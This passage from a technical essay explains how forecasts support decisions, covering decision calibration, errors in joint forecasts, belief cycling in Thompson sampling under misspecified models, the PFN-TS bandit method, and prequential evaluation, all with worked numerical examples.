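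Kiyani and colleagues prove that the agent can go back to taking forecasts at face value well before they are fully calibrated. The trader needs only two checks. On days with forecasts above 25%, the frequency of rain must match the average forecast, and the same must hold on days with forecasts below 25%. This property is called decision calibration. A problem with ten possible actions needs ten checks, and a developer can make one forecaster pass the checks of many users at once.

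The result concerns the worst case, so a decision-calibrated forecast can still mislead. Suppose half the forecasts above 25% are 30% and the other half are 50%, while the true frequencies are 20% and 60%. Both the forecasts and the frequencies average 40%, so the forecaster passes the check, but the trader loses an average of £5 on each 30% day. She has no safer policy if she knows only that the forecaster passed, because the true frequency on those days could also have been 40%.

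Kiyani and colleagues ran two experiments using the guarantee that a neural network's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, which networks trained to minimise squared error acquire more or less automatically. In one, the agent chose a bicycle-hire scheme's capacity from a forecast of daily riders. In the other, it chose how much to invest from a forecast of house prices. The table shows the average payoff for an agent that takes the forecasts at face value and for one that follows the conservative rule. The researchers designed the altered data to hurt the face-value agent as much as the guarantee allows.

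| Task and data | Face value | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, altered data | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| House prices, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| House prices, altered data | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The results agree with the theory, but they don't show that the conservative rule does better in practice. On these numbers, conditions as bad as the altered data would have to occur about 37% of the time for bicycles, and 45% for house prices, for the conservative rule to break even.

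### Wrong joint forecasts

An agent can have calibrated forecasts for single events and still misjudge how often they happen together. Suppose the long-run shares of wet days in a country's towns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone offers a contract on a new town that pays £120 if both of the next two days are wet. Each day has a 50% chance of rain. If the first is wet, Laplace's rule raises the chance for the second to 2/3, so both are wet with probability 1/3 and the contract is worth £40.

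An agent that treats the two days as independent calculates a probability of 1/4 that both are wet, and so values the contract at £30. It will sell the contract for £35 and lose £5 on average. It also values a contract that pays £120 if at least one day is wet at £90, when the correct value is £80. Over many towns, it rains on half of all first days and half of all second days, so checking the separate 50% forecasts would not reveal the fault. The agent's probabilities are also coherent, because they are the same as those for independent tosses of a fair coin. The relative error grows with the number of days. For ten wet days in a row, the correct probability is 1/11, and the agent's is 1/1,024.

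*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a user, with the goal that the user enjoys at least one. Half the users are almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 each appeal to 62% of users. A service that ranks the films separately recommends 3 and 4, and about 13% of users enjoy neither. Recommending 1 and 2 satisfies almost everyone, although each appeals to only half the users.

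They also prove that accurate joint forecasts are enough for good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint forecast differs from the ideal Bayesian one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of d, an agent that acts on the forecast loses at most √(2d) on average. For the two days above, d is about 0.057 and the limit is 0.34. The limit covers every possible decision about those days, so it is loose for most of them. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that an agent with perfect forecasts for each separate outcome can still make decisions no better than random guesses.

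A learner that forecasts only one day ahead still has to keep track of more than its current forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of rain in a town with one wet day in one, and also in a town with 19 wet days in 28. If the next day is wet, the forecast should rise to 75% in the first town and 68% in the second. A learner that stored only "2/3" could not make both updates. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that a learner that updates as it goes can forecast almost perfectly only if it retains almost all the information in the past data about future outcomes jointly.

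*Safe Probability* (2016) concludes from cases like these that a wrong distribution is harmless if people use it only for questions where it is reliable. The agent that treats days as independent can safely set odds on single days, but someone has to stop it from setting odds on pairs of days.

### Choosing actions in order to learn

Joint forecasts matter most to an agent whose actions determine what it learns. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, nine of ten slot machines pay £1 half the time. The tenth either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The forecast for the next play is 50% on every machine, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer any of them. Over 100 plays, an agent that uses only the ordinary machines makes £50 on average, while one that tries the tenth machine first and keeps playing it only if it pays makes about £75.

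The difference shows up in forecasts of repeated plays, where two payouts in a row have probability 1/2 on the tenth machine and 1/4 on the others. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents that simulated several outcomes ahead consistently did better than agents that used one-step forecasts, both on problems like this and in choosing which cases to collect data on.

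A popular way to choose such actions is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. It tries uncertain actions often at first and less often as the posterior narrows. This works well when one of the models is right, but when none is, the agent can keep choosing actions that produce misleading data.

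### Belief cycling

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to a firm that sets a price while learning about demand. In an example that fits this set-up, the firm believes that each £1 on the price reduces sales by one unit, and it is unsure only whether sales at a price of zero would be 8 or 12. The best price is £4 in the first case and £6 in the second. Sales also vary randomly from week to week, with a standard deviation of 1.

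In fact the firm would sell 15 units at a price of zero, and each £1 on the price reduces sales by two. Suppose the firm starts with even odds on the two models and happens to charge £6. It sells about 3 units, whereas the high-demand model predicted 6 and the low-demand model predicted 2. The odds move to about 55 to 1 in favour of low demand, so the firm cuts its price to £4. It then sells about 7 units, whereas the low-demand model predicted 4 and the high-demand model predicted 8, and the odds return to even. The best price under each model leads to sales that are closer to the other model's prediction.

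This continues however much data the firm collects. It charges £6 about half the time, earning £18 a week instead of the £28 it would earn at £4. Its beliefs are coherent throughout, and it applies Bayes' rule exactly. In the regression with the wrong noise model, a posterior over finitely many inputs eventually recovered, but that learner did not influence its data.

Dai and colleagues trace the discovery of belief cycling to Nyarko, who showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can change its price forever. Their own contribution, for two models and two actions, is a complete classification of what Thompson sampling does. They measure, for each action, which model fits the resulting data better on average. When the models recommend different actions, there are three possible regimes:

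- **Self-defeating.** Each model fits worse on data from the action it recommends. The beliefs cycle, but the share of time the agent spends at each level of belief settles down.
- **Self-confirming.** Each model fits better on data from the action it recommends. The agent eventually becomes certain of one model, and chance events early on decide which.
- **Uniform dominance.** One model fits better whatever the agent does, and the agent becomes certain of it.

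The self-confirming regime can occur if the firm overestimates how strongly customers react to price. Suppose each £1 increase in price really reduces sales by only half a unit, and the firm would sell 7.5 units at a price of zero. At £6 it sells 4.5, which is closer to the high-demand model's 6 than to the low-demand model's 2. At £4 it sells 5.5, which is closer to the low-demand model's 4 than to the high-demand model's 8. If it starts with even odds on the two models, it has an even chance of ending up at £4 forever, where it earns £22 a week instead of £27.

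For more than two models, Dai and colleagues treat the posterior as a random process and ask whether it is stable. If its average movement always points back towards some mixture of all the models, the posterior keeps fluctuating around that mixture. If the movement points outwards, the agent abandons models one after another until it settles on a single model or cycles among a small group. Under some symmetry assumptions, cycling among all the models becomes harder as their number grows.

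Cycling also depends on how the firm's choices are limited. Dai and colleagues note that a firm with the same mistaken belief about price sensitivity settles on one price if it considers every possible level of demand and charges the price with the highest expected profit. Their analysis doesn't estimate how often deployed systems cycle, but it gives developers a reason to check whether data from each action favour the model that recommends that action.

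### Thompson sampling with a non-Bayesian predictor

An agent can avoid a narrow set of wrong models by using a flexible learner, but such a learner usually has no posterior to draw from. Wen and colleagues' agent instead simulates many outcomes for every action, infers each action's success rate from them and takes the action with the highest rate. They prove an upper bound on its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 340 if the joint forecasts are perfect and the agent simulates infinitely many outcomes. Simulating only 1,000 outcomes adds about 2,200. The proof uses a prior to infer the success rates, though Wen and colleagues conjecture that a simple average of the simulated outcomes would also work.

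PFN-TS (Tan et al., 2026) uses TabICL, a network trained on synthetic tables to imitate Bayesian prediction. TabICL forecasts the next reward, including its random noise, but Thompson sampling requires the uncertainty about the average reward. An agent that ignores this difference keeps trying an action with noisy rewards even after it has learned their average precisely.

PFN-TS estimates the uncertainty from how far the network's forecast has moved as data came in, as Fortini and colleagues do, but it checks the forecast only each time the data double. With 10,000 rows, this takes about 13 forecasts instead of 10,000. If m_t is the average reward that the network forecasts from the first t rows, the variance of the estimate after n rows is roughly

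$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} t_j\,\bigl(m_{t_j}-m_{t_{j-1}}\bigr)^2,\qquad t_j=2\,t_{j-1}.$$

For Laplace's rule, this gives nearly the usual posterior variance, as Fortini and colleagues' formula does. In each round, PFN-TS draws a value for every action from a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the network's forecast. It then takes the action with the highest draw.

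The network can learn about each action from a separate table, or about all of them from one table with an extra column for the action. PFN-TS starts with both and applies Dawid's principle to choose between them, keeping the one whose one-step forecasts have scored better under a proper scoring rule.

Tan and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of 16 problems, eight synthetic and eight based on real classification data, and repeated every run five times. They compared PFN-TS with six other methods. The table shows its average regret on five of the problems, alongside the regret of two versions of Thompson sampling, one with Bayesian regression trees and one with a linear model.

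| Problem | PFN-TS | Bayesian trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved rewards (the standard Friedman function) | 233 | 680 | 15,691 |
| Linear rewards | 261 | 570 | 67 |
| Rewards drawn from the tree model's prior | 51 | 51 | 301 |
| Eye state from brain recordings | 626 | 2,271 | 3,649 |
| Space shuttle data | 681 | 108 | 640 |

PFN-TS had the lowest average regret on six of the eight synthetic problems and six of the eight real ones. A linear model cannot represent curved rewards, and its regret on the Friedman problem varied enormously between runs, which is consistent with chance deciding whether the agent settled on a bad action. When the linear model was correct, it had about a quarter of the regret of PFN-TS. So PFN-TS is a good choice when the form of the rewards is unknown, but someone who knows the form can get much lower regret with a model that matches it.

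When Tan and colleagues drew actions from the network's forecasts of noisy rewards instead of from the estimated averages, the agent did much worse, which supports the reasoning behind the design. Always taking the action with the highest forecast was sometimes competitive on easy problems.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Tan and colleagues prove that PFN-TS's regret is at most that of exact Thompson sampling under the network's training prior, plus a term for the difference between the two methods' choices. A different choice in one round can change all the later data, so the theorem multiplies each round's difference by the number of rounds left. If the two methods' choice probabilities differed by one percentage point in every round, the extra term over 10,000 rounds would be about 50 times the largest possible regret. The bound is also an average over problems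 drawn from the training prior, and a real problem may not resemble them.

### Judging forecasts by the decisions they recommend

All these agents need a way to find out whether their forecasts are good enough to act on. Dawid and Vovk offer a method, prequential decision theory, that requires neither a prior nor a true model. Each day, a judge works out which action would be best if the forecast were right, and records the loss from that action once the outcome is known. The judge rejects the forecaster if a rival with the same information chooses actions whose total loss is lower by an amount that grows without limit.

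Suppose the trader's forecaster keeps saying 30% and it rains on 20% of days. Following the forecasts means covering the stall every day, which costs £25 a day, while a rival who never covers it loses £20 a day on average. After 100 days, the rival is about £500 ahead. If the 30% forecasts were right, the rival would be about £500 behind, with a standard deviation of about £460, so the result is more than two standard deviations from what the forecaster should expect. Dawid and Vovk prove that, with probability one, a rival's lead over a forecaster whose probabilities are right does not grow to infinity. Their proof requires the losses to have a fixed upper limit, but it assumes nothing about how the forecaster or the rival chose their numbers.

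If nobody has found a rival that would have lost less, a user has good reason to act on a non-Bayesian learner's forecasts for that kind of decision. The test also ignores errors that don't change the decision. A forecaster who says 90% when the true frequency is 40% still leads the trader to the right choice, although a proper scoring rule would penalise him heavily. But his record with the trader is no reason for someone whose protection costs £60 to rely on him, since his forecasts would lead that person to cover the stall when it isn't worth it.

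The method assumes that the outcomes would have been the same under the forecaster's advice and the rival's. That is true of rain, which doesn't depend on whether the trader covers her stall. The assumption fails when actions change the outcomes. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of breaking down each day unless someone services it that day. A breakdown costs £100, and a service costs £25. A program correctly forecasts a 30% risk without a service, so the owner services the machine every day for 100 days, pays £2,500 and sees no breakdowns. A rival who always forecasts 0% would have recommended no services. Scored on the same 100 outcomes, the rival has lost nothing and does better than the program. If the owner had followed the rival's advice, there would have been about 30 breakdowns, costing about £3,000. The proof that a calibrated forecast supports the best decisions also needs actions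 not to affect outcomes, which Simeone states as an assumption.

An agent's forecasting record can also be flawless because the agent has stopped trying the alternative. Suppose the firm in the example would sell 5 units a week at a price of zero, and each £1 added to the price reduces weekly sales by only a quarter of a unit. The low-demand model then fits better at both prices, so the firm becomes certain of it and charges £4. It sells 4 units a week on average, exactly as the model predicts, and earns £16. At £6 it would sell 3.5 units and earn £21, but the model wrongly predicts sales of 2, so the firm no longer charges that price. Its forecasts will pass every test that uses only those forecasts and its sales.

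Someone has to take the untried actions before they can be judged. In a trial of Drink Less, an app for people at risk of harmful drinking, researchers chose at random each day whether each of 349 participants got no message, a standard message or a tailored one, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Tan and colleagues used the data to estimate how PFN-TS would have performed. They counted only the days when the random choice matched the one PFN-TS would have made, and gave more weight to days when that choice was less probable. By this estimate, PFN-TS did better than the other methods at the end of the trial, but worse than the Bayesian trees earlier on. Success meant that the participant opened the app within an hour, so the estimate leaves out any effect a message had on later days.
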